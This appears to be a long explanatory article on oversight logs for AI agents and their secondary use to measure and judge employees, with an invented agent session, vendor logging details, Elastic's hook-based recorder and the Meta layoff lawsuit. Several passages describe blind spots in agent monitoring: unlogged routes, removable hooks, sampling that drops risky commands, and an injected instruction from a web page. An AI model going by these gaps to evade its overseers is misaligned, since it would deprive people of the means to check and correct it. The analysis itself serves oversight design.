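# Oversight logs of AI agents used for analytics and workplace surveillance

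## What an AI agent's oversight log records and who can read it

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, web browsers and company software. For example, an agent dealing with a billing error might open the code, run the tests, change a file and report back, while a chatbot would only answer a question about the error. Many companies that use agents record what people asked the agents to do, what the agents did and which actions a person approved. This record is an oversight log if the company keeps it so that people can check the agent or investigate it after something goes wrong. European law will soon require logs from certain high-risk systems.

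The same log also records information about the employee who gave the agent its work, including when they started, what they asked for, how much computing they used, and how often they accepted the results. An employer can count all of this. Doing so is secondary use, the use of a record for a purpose other than the one that justified collecting it. People who want agents well supervised disagree about whether employers should do this, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the logs contain.

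The basic unit of an oversight log is the trace, the ordered record of one agent session from the first instruction to the last action. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides an agent's run into inputs (the task, the settings and the available tools), a loop in which the model writes something, acts and takes in the result, and outputs. The paper is about benchmark tests, but this division fits office work just as well. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, describes the records as semi-structured. Some fields are fixed, such as the identity of the model and which step started which, and the rest is free text, including whatever the user typed.

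### The person in the record

An oversight log is of little use if it names nobody, because after an accident people need to know who requested the work and who approved it. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a standard record, developed at the software company JFrog, that links agent sessions to the code they produced. Each record must include the login or email address of the owner, the person accountable for the work, and can also list the people who reviewed it. The record identifies employees by design, and removing them would defeat part of its purpose.

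The prompt, which the employee wrote, may well also include the deadline, the customer's name, or an admission that the employee has never understood this part of the system.

Even a log that does not identify agents attributes their actions to a person. Elastic's *13 million tool calls*, which describes how the search and security software company logs its own staff's agents, explains that a coding agent works under the developer's account, inside programs the developer launched, so ordinary security monitoring cannot distinguish the agent's commands from the developer's.

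One exception is Anthropic's agent Claude when staff call it from a shared chat channel. It works there under an identity that belongs to the whole organisation, and Anthropic warns administrators not to rely on the user fields to find out who called it. This protects the employee's privacy but makes it harder for an investigator to identify who made a request.

### An invented session, measured twice

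In the fictional session below, a programmer named Dana Ortiz asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a company's invoicing system. The types of log field are real, and Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, describes nearly all of them. AI companies measure and bill use in tokens, which are units of text somewhat shorter than an average English word.

| Time | Event | Detail | Decision |
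|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Session starts | dana.ortiz@example.com, session 7f3a | |
| 09:02:41 | Prompt | "Swiss invoices charge VAT twice. Find out why and fix it. I don't know this module." | |
| 09:02:55 | File read | Tax rules file | A standing rule allows it |
| 09:04:05 | Command | Run tests on a copy of the customer database | Dana approves after 42 seconds |
| 09:06:30 | File edit | Add 18 lines to the tax rules file | Dana approves after 6 seconds |
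| 09:08:12 | Command | Delete stored invoices so that the system rebuilds them | Dana approves after 3 seconds |
| 09:10:20 | Command | Install a package from an unfamiliar website | Dana refuses after 15 seconds |
| 09:15:10 | Session ends | 84,000 tokens, 13 minutes | |

If the company treats the three commands as risky, the oversight measure shows that a person decided on all three, approving two and refusing one, after waits of 42, 3 and 15 seconds. A safety reviewer would probably look more closely at the 3-second wait, because that is little time to consider deleting stored invoices.

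The same rows also provide the staff measure, which is one session and 18 lines of accepted code. If Dana runs three more sessions that day and accepts another 77 lines, her total is four sessions and 95 lines, which somebody can compare with a colleague's nine sessions and 400 lines. Both measures use the decision column, and they conflict slightly because Dana accepts no code while she is reading a request before approving it.

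Both numbers can mislead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on earlier research on security warnings to argue that a permission request does not ensure that the user understands it or weighs the consequences. Dana may have spent the 42 seconds reading carefully or taking a phone call. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis still to be tested, that developers look less closely as requests pile up in a session. It also recommends that teams treat approving an agent's actions and reviewing its code as separate checks. In Dana's case, a colleague could review the 18 lines carefully and never learn that the invoices were gone.

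Counts of approvals and refusals can also mislead. Claude Code logs the source of each decision, which may be a setting, an automatic script or the user, and a user's approval may cover one action or all later actions of that type. OpenAI (2026) describes a mode for its own coding agent, Codex, in which a second agent approves low-risk requests so that people are interrupted less often. Counting every approval as a human one therefore overstates how much human supervision took place. In Claude Code, a refused action produces a decision event but no result event, so an analyst who looks only at result events would conclude that the user never refused anything.

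Unless a company changes the default settings, it will have better data on how much an employee uses an agent than on how well the employee oversees it. Once a company switches on Claude Code's data export, the standard metrics cover sessions, lines of code, commits (saved sets of code changes) and active time, including time at the keyboard. The wait for a permission decision has its own field only in a tracing feature that is still in beta and off by default. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern across research systems, whose logs commonly hold inputs, outputs, timing and context but less often hold the agent's reasons or the permissions under which it acted. The difference is partly due to defaults, which an administrator can change.

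### Where companies collect the log

Dana's table is based on a recorder inside the agent. A recorder could also go in three other places, and in each it would capture a different part of her morning.

**The AI product**, meaning the agent program and the maker's servers behind it, keeps the fullest record, including prompts, replies, tool calls, approvals and tokens. Wang and colleagues found that most logging systems work from inside the agent's own software. Such systems record the agent's report of its actions. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) note that a declared command does not prove that the command ran, and that a tool may start another program or open another file without these logs showing it. Coverage also depends on how staff reach the product and where it runs. The audit export for Codex leaves out work that staff do with an API key, a credential that lets a program reach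 the model directly. A settings file on an employee's laptop does not configure logging for Claude Code sessions that run in the cloud.

**The gateway to the model** is a server between the company's agents and the AI model. Kainan and Hershman describe this kind of recorder as a proxy that needs no cooperation from the agent program and captures whatever passes through it. That includes the text sent in each direction and the size of each request, so the gateway is a natural place to track cost. In Dana's session, it would capture the model's request to delete the invoices and, a moment later, the agent's message that it had done so. It would not capture the deletion itself or Dana's three-second approval, which happened on her own screen. The gateway also records nothing from an agent that reaches a model by another route.

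**The gateway to the tools** sits between the agent and the company's databases, ticket systems and other agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as checking permissions, slowing down runaway loops, stripping sensitive data out of requests, and giving all the calls in one piece of work a shared trace number. The trace number matters once agents hand work to other agents, because one user request can turn into hundreds of tool calls within seconds. The gateway would record a query to the live customer database but not Dana's edit to a file on her own laptop. Its log often lacks the prompt that led to the query, so a reviewer can see what the agent fetched but has to look elsewhere for the reason.

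An agent's actions take effect on **the employee's machine**, where software can detect programs starting, files opening and network connections forming, whether or not the agent reported them. These events are hard to interpret. *AgentSight* (2025) gives the example of an instruction to find and fix a bug in a login module, which reaches the operating system as a series of file reads, a compiler run and some tests. Someone then has to separate these events from everything else the computer was doing and judge whether they were a fair way to carry out the instruction.

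One remedy is to collect records in several places and join them, and Wong and Chen built a system that does part of this. Matching records by time goes wrong when several agents work at once, and a wrong match can attribute one agent's action to another. If every agent session carries an employee's email address, the action is also attributed to the wrong employee. Wong and Chen consider a wrong match potentially worse than recording "unknown", so their system links a command to a program only when exactly one candidate fits. In tests where the evidence of the true program was missing, it still sometimes linked the command to the wrong one. The portable version of their monitoring also made the test workloads take 62% to 409% longer at the median.

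Joining logs cannot recover a session that no recorder captured. Kainan and Hershman add that a digital signature shows that nobody has altered a log since it was signed, but not that the log was complete or true to begin with.

### How the makers divide the data

Companies mostly take what the makers offer, and the makers split the record up in different ways.

OpenAI's *Governance* page describes three ways to access Codex data. The Analytics Dashboard is for administrators and people with an analytics role. It has charts of active users and spending, and a table of users sortable by credits, tokens or current streak. The Analytics API supplies similar figures to a company's other software, with one row per user unless the caller asks for company totals. The Compliance API is for audits and investigations, and is the only one of the three that provides the text of prompts and responses,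 along with the user, time and model.

The analytics data contains counts and the audit logs contain content, and both include Dana's name. Analytics requests can reach back 90 days, while OpenAI keeps the audit logs for up to 30 days. A company that exported nothing could still count Dana's sessions from two months ago but could no longer read what she had asked for.

OpenAI deliberately omits some numbers from its Compliance API. It leaves out the count of lines of code, which the company calls "a bit of a noisy proxy for productivity" and says can encourage the wrong behaviour. It also leaves out the acceptance rate, because users accept almost everything. Both points are reasons to doubt rankings of programmers by accepted code.

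OpenAI uses its internal Codex logs for both security and analytics. When a security alarm goes off on a machine where Codex is running, another AI agent reviews the logs (the original request, the approvals, the results, any blocked connections) and passes its analysis to the security team. OpenAI also uses the logs to track how internal adoption is changing and which tools staff use. The stated purposes are benign, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it scores individuals, but the account does show that oversight logs can be put to a second use without collecting new data.

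GitHub's usage reports for its coding assistant, Copilot, count activity and do not include the text of prompts. According to GitHub's documentation, the per-user report gives each person's username, prompts sent, suggestions accepted, lines of code added, AI credits used and "adoption phase". In July 2026, GitHub added sessions, requests and tokens per user for its Copilot app (GitHub, 2026). GitHub leaves any team with fewer than five Copilot users out of the report that maps people to teams, but the per-user report still lists the members of those teams by username.

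GitHub is fairly strict about who can view Copilot usage metrics on its platform. According to GitHub's *Copilot usage metrics dashboard and API in public preview*, the metrics were off by default for most customers and, once enabled, were available to enterprise administrators and billing managers. GitHub's *Track Copilot code generation metrics in a dashboard* also lists anyone with a custom role that includes permission to view them. Line managers are not on that list. But an authorised person can download the per-user data as a file, and GitHub's permissions don't control who can read that file.

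Microsoft's audit log for Copilot, its family of assistants built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other products, records the user, the time, the application and the files that Copilot opened. For the conversation itself, Microsoft lists only message identifiers. Companies that already have auditing turned on get this log without further setup, and Microsoft keeps it for 180 days by default.

Microsoft stores the text of prompts and responses separately, copying it to a hidden folder in the employee's own mailbox. The employee normally cannot open this folder, but compliance staff can search it with legal discovery tools. They can still find a chat after the employee deletes it. Under a 30-day retention policy, for example, a chat deleted on day 10 remains searchable until day 30, and usually for some days after that. Microsoft warns that users cannot tell from what they see in the app what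 the company still holds.

A log without conversation text can still reveal a lot. Anthropic lets administrators of its desktop app export "metadata only", but it explains that in some setups that metadata includes the user's email address, and it also includes the paths of the folders they worked in. A folder name such as "redundancy-plan" or "grievance" can reveal what the user was working on.

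There is much less evidence about who actually reads the records than about who could. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, reviewed the makers' documents and some British employment cases and reported that, as of 30 September, no employer had been shown to have disciplined someone for what they typed into a company AI tool. Such cases may exist but not be public.

### Thirteen million tool calls at Elastic

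Elastic's own system shows how quickly such a log grows. The company gave hundreds of developers a coding agent called Cursor, then realised it had no record of what the agent was doing on their laptops. Cursor can run a company's own script at set points, called hooks, such as before a command, after an edit or when a session starts. Elastic wrote a script of about 280 lines that approves and logs every action, and sent it to the company's machines in May 2026. In the first two months, it collected over 13 million events, or roughly 14,000 per person, from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 people.

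Each line of Elastic's log has the time, the user's name and email address, the machine, the session, the tool, and the command or file path. Elastic decided not to log prompts, responses or the contents of files, and says this made the conversation with its engineers "straightforward instead of adversarial". Before the rollout, it also published an internal page on what it would collect, who could query it and why. Elastic admits that without the prompt, nobody can tell from the log what the agent was trying to do. The script also keeps an unaltered copy of the data Cursor sends, so any field Cursor adds in an update enters the log before anyone at Elastic has considered whether it should.

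The log can miss some activity. A developer with administrator rights can remove the hooks or edit the script, though a busy machine that suddenly stops reporting is a warning sign. The log also omits any work done under a personal Cursor account.

Elastic calls the logs "a detailed record of how individual engineers work". It hides these fields from its general security staff and gives full access only to the small team that runs the system. Yet one of its two dashboards has a panel that shows activity per user. The team also soon began to query the logs for other purposes, such as listing which outside tool servers the agents connect to and how many people use each. Elastic says the question of who runs which server "has nothing to do with security". The query found more than 300 servers, 86% of which had only one or two users.

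## How employers use agent records to measure and judge staff

Elastic's team counted servers when it began to query its agent log for purposes other than security, but other employers use such logs to measure their staff. The mildest reason is to check the bill, and the harshest alleged reason is to decide whom to lay off. Employers admit to some of the milder uses. The evidence for the harsher ones comes from anonymous staff, leaked documents and a lawsuit whose central claim the employer denies.

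Press reports on this subject often mix data from the AI tools' own records, such as tokens, sessions and accepted lines of code, with data from separate monitoring software. That software records what a person does on a work computer whether or not an agent is involved. A company could restrict access to its agent logs and still run the monitoring software, so an argument about reusing logs covers only part of what worries staff.

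### Bills, dashboards and leaderboards

Agents are billed by the token, so someone has to check the token counts. In the invented example, Dana Ortiz's session used 84,000 tokens, and a finance team might want to know whether that is normal for work on a billing fault. The answer has little effect on her. Finance can charge her department without knowing her name, and needs the name only when something has gone wrong, such as an agent running in a loop all night.

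An adoption dashboard uses the same token count to measure whether staff use AI as much as the company hopes, so a higher number is better. If the company also tracks cost, it has a reason to want Dana's count of 84,000 to be lower, and she may not know which measure her manager cares about.

Thompson's *Companies track employee AI usage for performance metrics, raising privacy concerns* reports that companies including JPMorgan, KPMG, Amazon and Meta track how employees use AI, and that they use the figures to press staff to make it part of their daily routine. The AI makers' own per-user reports would be the easiest source of such figures.

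Salesforce, which sells business software and AI agents, acknowledges that it tracks employees' AI use on dashboards. A spokesperson told Semjonova (2026), in *Salesforce Is Tracking How Employees Use AI*, that the company uses them "to understand AI tool adoption and identify roadblocks" and expects usage to vary between teams. The news site 404 Media had earlier reported a dashboard that showed which tools each team used, including ChatGPT, and how much. This use is fairly mild if the figures are reported only by team. 404 Media also reported that Salesforce gives staff digital badges with titles such as "Champion" and "Legend", but these depend on training courses, not agent logs.

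Some Amazon employees told reporters that the company tracks their AI use and pushes them to use AI in every part of their work, even where it slows them down. One software engineer, Denny, feared "being let go in the next layoff" for not fully adopting AI. Such fear may be why some employees reportedly inflate their usage figures. It shows how staff understand the tracking, but it is not evidence that Amazon uses token counts to decide whom to dismiss.

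A dashboard becomes a leaderboard when it ranks employees by name and senior people look at the ranking. An anonymous source told Semjonova that senior people at Salesforce follow individual employees' token consumption, that the figures connect to the company's "Employee 360" performance profiles, and that someone takes note when an employee ranks poorly. The source also said that the company brings its heaviest users together to guide the others, and that nobody had explicitly threatened layoffs for low use.

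Salesforce replied that it "does not have companywide AI usage leaderboards", which would still be true if one division kept one. Semjonova infers from this that some parts of the company probably have them, which seems a little strong, because a company with no leaderboards at all could have given the same answer. The claim about individual token tracking comes from a single source. If it is right, the data comes from AI usage records and requires no extra monitoring software.

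Semjonova also heard that some Salesforce employees, particularly those without a technical background, are afraid to admit they need help with AI. Salesforce says that 91% of its staff are confident using AI in their daily work. Both could be true, but a survey that asks employees whether they are confident is a poor way to identify those who are afraid to say they aren't.

### Reviews and discipline

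The consequences are larger in performance reviews, which can affect pay and promotion, but the evidence is weaker. A Salesforce employee told 404 Media that the company either already counts AI use towards performance ratings or is about to start. Salesforce has denied a link between reviews and its training badges, which is narrower than denying that AI use affects ratings.

The American Bazaar repeated an online post claiming that Meta now grades every employee on "AI-driven impact", but added the caution "if accurate". According to Particle News's summary of leaked documents, Meta's guidance ties reviews to AI-driven impact. The summary also describes an internal target for the first half of 2026 that 65% of engineers would have AI write over 75% of the code they committed.

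That target affects individual engineers even if no manager mentions it in a review. To learn whether 65% of engineers have passed 75%, a company needs a figure for each engineer, whereas it can work out the total share of its code that AI wrote without knowing who wrote what. The individual figures would probably come from matching coding agents' records against the code each person submitted. They would closely resemble the lines-of-code count that OpenAI leaves out of its compliance data.

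Meta has denied using AI usage as a basis for performance reviews. The denial and the leaked guidance could both be accurate, since impact is different from usage. An engineer who saves a week of work with two good prompts has a large impact but uses few tokens. But a manager who has to grade 15 people on impact needs evidence of it, and may rely on usage figures because they are readily available.

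All of these uses involve counts. An employer could also discipline someone for the words of a prompt, but Illingworth stated that no employer had been shown to do so by 30 September, and the cases described here are consistent with that. The reports about Salesforce and Amazon concern how much people used AI, and the AI-usage part of the lawsuit against Meta mostly does too.

The nearest case Illingworth found involved ordinary workplace messages, not prompts or agent logs. After a single report of misuse at a contact centre in Dundee, the telecoms company BT went through three months of Microsoft Teams messages and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. Both won unfair dismissal claims and were awarded £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers had approached the matter "with a completely closed mind". Microsoft keeps the text of Copilot conversations where compliance staff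 can search it, so an employer could run the same kind of search on what people typed to an AI assistant.

### The suit by 26 Meta employees

In April 2026, Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce, and began the cuts on 20 May. Twenty-six of the people selected sued anonymously in federal court in northern California on 13 July, alleging that Meta had used AI systems to choose them and that the choice had penalised people for taking leave. Carrier Management (2026) described the case as apparently the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in layoffs.

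*26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) reported that the 26 Meta employees had all taken legally protected leave and had asked for or received an accommodation for a disability. Eight were women who had taken maternity or pregnancy leave, four were men who had taken parental leave, and one was a woman who had cared for a relative and later taken bereavement leave.

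The plaintiffs describe a "constellation" of internal systems that scored, ranked and selected staff. The table groups the inputs they name by type of record. These inputs are listed in Sellers (2026), *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, and Ars Technica (2026), *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans*.

| Alleged input | What it drew on, according to the plaintiffs | Kind of record |
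|---|---|---|
| AI token dashboards | Each employee's use of AI tools, with labels such as "AI Native", "AI First" and "AI Enabled" | Usage metrics from AI tools |
| Metamate | Scores from Meta's internal AI assistant | Unclear: its own usage records, other data, or both |
| "Second brain" agents | Employees' communications and documents | Ordinary work records |
| Productivity scores | Keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history, messages and email | Separate monitoring of work computers |
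| Performance rankings | Reviews that partly reflected AI adoption | Personnel records, with usage metrics possibly mixed in |

Only the token dashboards clearly reuse AI records. They may draw on the same sessions as an oversight log would, but nothing in the reported allegations suggests that Meta searched logs it kept to supervise agents. The case is a test of usage metrics combined with a good deal of conventional surveillance, so commentators who treat it as a test of oversight logs are stretching it.

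The plaintiffs argue that many of Meta's scores put people who took leave at a disadvantage "by design", because nobody can accumulate them while on leave. For example, if two engineers each use 2 million tokens in every month they work, one who works for six months reaches 12 million, while one who spends three of those months on parental leave reaches 6 million. A dashboard that ranks by total would make the second engineer look half as committed to AI.

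Dividing by months worked would fix that example, since both engineers would then average 2 million tokens a month. It would not help a third engineer who works all six months but uses 1 million tokens a month because of a disability. Someone has to review that engineer's case individually, and the plaintiffs say Meta never did this. Dividing by months worked would also reduce privacy, because whoever runs the dashboard would need to know who had been on leave and when. That means joining AI usage data to some of the most sensitive files an employer holds.

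Meta denies the whole account. "Workforce management and organizational decisions were and are made by people, not AI," it said in a statement. In court it relied on a declaration by Linh Doan, a human resources director, who listed the layoff criteria as job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting lines. Doan said leave and disability played no part. Meta has also denied choosing whom to lay off based on AI usage.

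That last denial matters more than the statement about people and AI, because a director could sort a spreadsheet by token use and cut the bottom tenth. A person would have made that decision, but employees would still have lost their jobs over a usage metric. The listed criteria also include past performance ratings, which the plaintiffs say partly reflected AI adoption. If they did, token counts could have affected the layoffs indirectly, even if nobody opened a token dashboard in May.

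In one of the plaintiffs' allegations, a man with a serious health condition says that his manager discouraged him from taking medical leave and warned that it would get him selected for the coming layoffs. Perhaps the manager knew how the scores worked, or perhaps managers were choosing people themselves and held leave against them. The second would be just as unlawful but would have little to do with AI.

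### What the court decided and what it left to arbitration

On 17 July, Judge William Orrick refused the plaintiffs' request for a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that would have kept them employed while their claims went ahead. He found that they had raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower bar than showing that they would probably win. On the evidence about AI, he wrote that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is* explains that the judge believed he had to take Meta at its word because the plaintiffs had nothing to rebut it with.

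Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* lists five harms that the plaintiffs claimed, including the loss of health insurance, leave and unvested shares. Judge Orrick also held that money or similar relief could later remedy all of them except the loss of immigration status. Four plaintiffs held work visas that Meta sponsored and faced a grace period of up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Orrick ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected those four.

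A hearing on a longer-lasting preliminary injunction followed on 24 August. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that Orrick said the plaintiffs were unlikely to get the injunction, because the record so far did not persuade him that they would probably succeed. He thought their claims likely belonged in arbitration, where they could ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. These remarks indicated how he would rule, but they did not settle whether Meta had used the token counts.

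As a condition of working at Meta, the plaintiffs had agreed to arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. They came to court only under a narrow exception for temporary orders, and they cannot bring a class action. Carlton Fields (2026) notes that each claim goes to an individual, confidential hearing, so what one of the 26 plaintiffs learns about Meta's dashboards may never reach the other 25. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers not involved in the case, told Wiessner that someone who proved a system discriminatory would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees".

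Arbitration reveals little to outsiders about how employers use AI records, though it may well be faster and cheaper than going to court, as companies say. Brian Markovitz, an employment lawyer interviewed in *Wave of the Future* (Black, 2026), expects these disputes to end in confidential decisions that set little precedent. In a long-running case, by contrast, Workday, which sells hiring software, has to answer job applicants' discrimination claims in open court because the applicants never signed an arbitration agreement with it.

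Usage records would settle the Meta case. If managers asked Metamate to rank their staff, and Meta logs what people type to Metamate, the log would show it. Records of who opened or downloaded the token dashboards in April and May would also help. The plaintiffs asked the court to make Meta preserve all its data, and their lawyers complained that "Meta holds virtually all the relevant information". Orrick accepted part of this point, writing that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, would be needed in arbitration to test whether Meta's witnesses were credible.

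The logs that employees fear could also be their best evidence. Deleting prompts after 30 days protects staff from a curious manager, but it may also destroy the only proof of what the manager asked. The plaintiffs need a lawyer, an arbitrator and a successful request to get such records, while Meta can consult them at any time.

### Recording staff to train agents

Meta also records how its employees work to train AI agents. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes software, called the Model Capability Initiative, that captures mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on US employees' computers. Meta began installing it in April 2026. The Free Press Journal reported that the software covers a list of approved programs, including Gmail, Google's chat service, the code editor VS Code and Metamate. It also reported that employees put up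 flyers against the software shortly before the May layoffs.

Meta set up the keystroke capture for training from the start, so it differs from reusing an oversight log. A rule that only bans secondary use would not cover it, so staff who object have to object to the collection itself.

Agent logs and screen recordings also differ in what they contain. Dana's agent log shows how the agent looked for the double VAT charge, and it records Dana only when she typed an instruction or answered a request. A recording of her screen, mouse and keyboard would show how she does the job by hand, including which window she opens first, what she copies and where she hesitates. A company that wants agents to operate ordinary office software would want these details, which an agent log lacks. A keystroke recorder can also capture text that nobody ever sends. If Dana first typed that she had never understood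 the invoicing system, then deleted it and wrote "I don't know this module", the agent log would keep only the second version.

The consequences of using recordings to train agents are also harder to rank. Dana may see no effect this year, and no manager ever needs to look at her recording. The risk is to her whole occupation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes a Reuters account of an internal Meta plan from January 2026 for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees. *The Pulse* says the idea was to shrink many teams by up to 60%. This doesn't show that the recordings led to anyone's dismissal, but it does explain why staff might see recording their work to train agents and planning for smaller teams as parts of the same project.

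The lawsuit may point to a more direct link. The plaintiffs say that Meta built productivity scores from keystrokes, mouse activity and screen content, which is close to what the training software collects. They also list browser history and email data, so they may be describing another system. If they do mean the training software, they are accusing Meta of reusing training data to judge staff, which would be secondary use after all, though of a training set rather than an oversight log.

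The two kinds of record also overlap in Metamate, since it is one of the approved programs. When an employee types a prompt there, the keystroke recorder can capture it separately from anything the assistant logs. Tight controls on the assistant's log would not protect the recorder's copy.

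## The case for using one record for safety, cost and productivity

Most people who favour reusing agent logs want to avoid duplicate record-keeping and are not thinking about layoffs. Security staff need to reconstruct incidents and finance staff need to explain the bill. Both need to know which agent ran, when, and on whose account, so recording it all twice looks wasteful.

Health informatics, the field that deals with medical records and their software, has a slogan for this view, "collect once, use many times". In *Collect Once, Use Many*, Cimino (2007) complained that clinicians recorded a patient's medicines in the notes and then reported them again on other forms, while hospitals ran whole departments to extract billing details from the notes. *Health Data Processes* identifies collection as the main source of cost and difficulty, so the savings come from collecting data jointly.

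Cimino added the condition that staff record the data in standard codes. A program that assigns beds by searching for the word "female" fails if the notes contain "woman" instead. A program that checks an order for aspirin against a patient's reported reaction to Bufferin, a brand of aspirin, misses the danger unless both entries carry a code for the ingredient.

The principle fits agent logs imperfectly. In a hospital, sharing a record saves a nurse from typing the same thing twice, but software writes agent logs automatically, so sharing them saves mainly storage and engineering time. Cimino's examples also mostly benefit the patient whose record is shared. Dana Ortiz, the programmer in the invented session, benefits less when her manager learns her token count. The principle also encourages people to collect more data. *Influence of data quality on computed Dutch hospital quality indicators*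 recommends recording enough detail for every foreseeable use, including research and the early detection of epidemics. That is sensible for a hospital, but an employer who followed the same advice would log anything about the staff that someone might later want to know.

### Who pays for the log

A safety log provides no benefit until something goes wrong, so it is hard to get funding for one. If engineers and accountants rely on the same log, they will help pay for it.

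Charity Majors, who co-founded the software-monitoring company Honeycomb, argued in a piece for the company (2024) that businesses pay to store the same data again for every tool they buy, and should instead "Store it once, and use it for everything." In *How many pillars of observability can you fit on the head of a pin?*, Majors calls the number of copies a company's "cost multiplier", and in another post on the same blog hopes to see product, marketing and sales data in the same store. Honeycomb sells such a store, and Majors is writing about software in general, not about supervising agents or staff.

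The US government has tried requiring security logging and relying on security budgets to pay for it. The White House budget office (OMB) told agencies to reach the top tier of logging by August 2023. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that three of 23 had done so and 17 were still at the bottom tier, rated "not effective". According to National Academies slides on these findings, 17 agencies needed more storage, and one official would have had to triple the size of the team. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that the government has revised the rules after the data became expensive to maintain. Supporters of sharing would have predicted these problems, but the problems don't show that a second group of users would have paid for the logs.

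Nissan is a small example of how commercial spending can also pay for a safety tool. According to TechTarget's *Ethical AI surveillance balances oversight and transparency*, the carmaker first explored using cameras at its Mississippi plant to analyse assembly workers' movements and improve efficiency and training. It later realised that the same cameras could identify postures likely to cause injury.

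The drawback of commercial funding is that it goes to what commercial users value. In June 2023, an alarm nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" helped the State Department discover intruders in its Microsoft email. The alarm relied on records that came only with a premium licence, as ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* explains. The official review, quoted by rAVe Pubs, found that Microsoft could turn on better logging for victims who lacked that licence but could not give them past logs.

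Commercial users also want to discard some of the record. Honeycomb usually controls cost by sampling, which means keeping only a share of the events. In the newer form, the software selects events after each request has finished, so it can keep the failures and drop most of the routine successes. An engineer investigating slow software loses little this way. But Dana's deletion of the stored invoices was a routine success, because the command ran without error. A sampler that kept every failure and one success in 100 would almost certainly have discarded it, along with her three-second approval.

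Supporters can reply that a company should exempt approvals and risky commands from sampling, and this seems right. The exemption may not cost much. At Elastic, agents read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands, so a company could sample the reads and keep every command, as long as it also kept every read of a password or key file.

Sharing one record may not reduce the total cost. Majors cites the research firm Gartner's observation that heavy use is one of the biggest causes of monitoring costs, because people grow attached to the tools and nobody can take them away. A safety team might not mind, because managers are unlikely to cut a log that half the company uses every day.

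### Gaps that daily users find

A log that nobody reads can be broken for months. When Elastic rolled out its recorder, the deployment software reported success everywhere, but no data arrived because the coding agent Cursor loads new settings only when it restarts.

The log's format was also a problem. Elastic's first version stored each event much as Cursor sent it, with the useful details nested three levels deep and arranged differently for each type of event. All the data was there, but the team only discovered how awkward it was to use when it tried to build dashboards. It then moved the command, file path and tool name to the top level of every entry, which is roughly what Cimino wanted hospitals to do.

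Something similar happens on hospital wards. *CogStack*, which describes a system for searching patient records at a large British hospital, notes that staff can resolve missing or inconsistent entries when these become relevant to a patient's care. The best objection comes from the same passage, which says that people who reuse the records later, for research for example, usually cannot correct them. By that reasoning, a human resources analyst might rely on Dana's log every week without ever correcting it.

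People also repair only the parts of a log they use. Finance would notice missing token counts but has no reason to notice missing records of refused commands. At Elastic, the team that ran the log made the repairs, so they are evidence that using a log often helps, but not that sharing it with other departments does.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 74% said that their organisations kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 65% to check that it worked or to find faults. People therefore already use these records in everyday work. However, 16% had found problems with the records, such as missing details. The published figures do not compare heavily used records with neglected ones, so they don't show whether regular use makes records better.

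The argument is more convincing where a commercial user of the record has information that the safety team lacks. Suppose an AI provider bills a company for 100 million tokens in a month, but the company's log accounts for only 80 million. A fifth of the company's use was not logged. The finance team has a reason to compare these figures every month, while the safety team may never see the invoice.

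These first two arguments do little to justify giving managers records on named people. Departmental totals are enough for finance, and someone investigating the missing 20 million tokens needs to know which machines or accounts they came from, not who uses agents the most.

### Knowing what is normal

Names matter more for the third argument, that nobody can judge an agent's behaviour without context. As part of their ordinary work, Elastic's agents constantly read files that contain passwords and connection settings. If a machine normally has about four such reads a day, 20 in an hour from outside the agent's current project are worth checking. To know that four is normal, the company has to keep records of many uneventful days. Those records are also adoption data, which makes it hard to separate a "safety log" from a "usage log" when the data is collected.

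Investigators also need to know where an instruction came from. Deleting the stored invoices is reasonable if Dana asked for them to be rebuilt, but alarming if the instruction came from a malicious web page. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) follows an agent's action through seven stages, from permission (who authorised what) to contestation (whether someone affected can challenge it).

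But an investigator's need for Dana's name doesn't justify letting her manager browse her sessions. Shi and DiFranzo want developers, auditors, users and affected outsiders to get different views of the same source record. They also doubt that more visibility produces more accountability. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they reviewed, 37 clearly described traces, but only two clearly described ways to recover from a bad action, and only one clearly described ways to contest a bad action. Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that companies may have controls they don't describe publicly. Still, a company that cites its large log as proof of good supervision may have no way to correct mistakes.

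Supporters of reuse reasonably argue that one incident is hard to interpret without the person's history. Suppose Dana approves a deletion request in three seconds. If she usually spends 40 seconds on such requests, this was a lapse. If she spends three seconds on everything, she has stopped reading the requests. If all her colleagues do the same, the company probably has a badly designed approval step, and retraining Dana won't help. Team figures would reveal the design problem but couldn't show whether Dana's quick approval was a lapse or her usual practice.

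This is the best argument for keeping ongoing records on named people. It supports giving those records to whoever supervises the agents, but not using them in Dana's annual review. Supervisors may need to see them only when an alarm goes off, since software can work out what is normal for a machine without revealing whose it is.

### Knowing what the money buys

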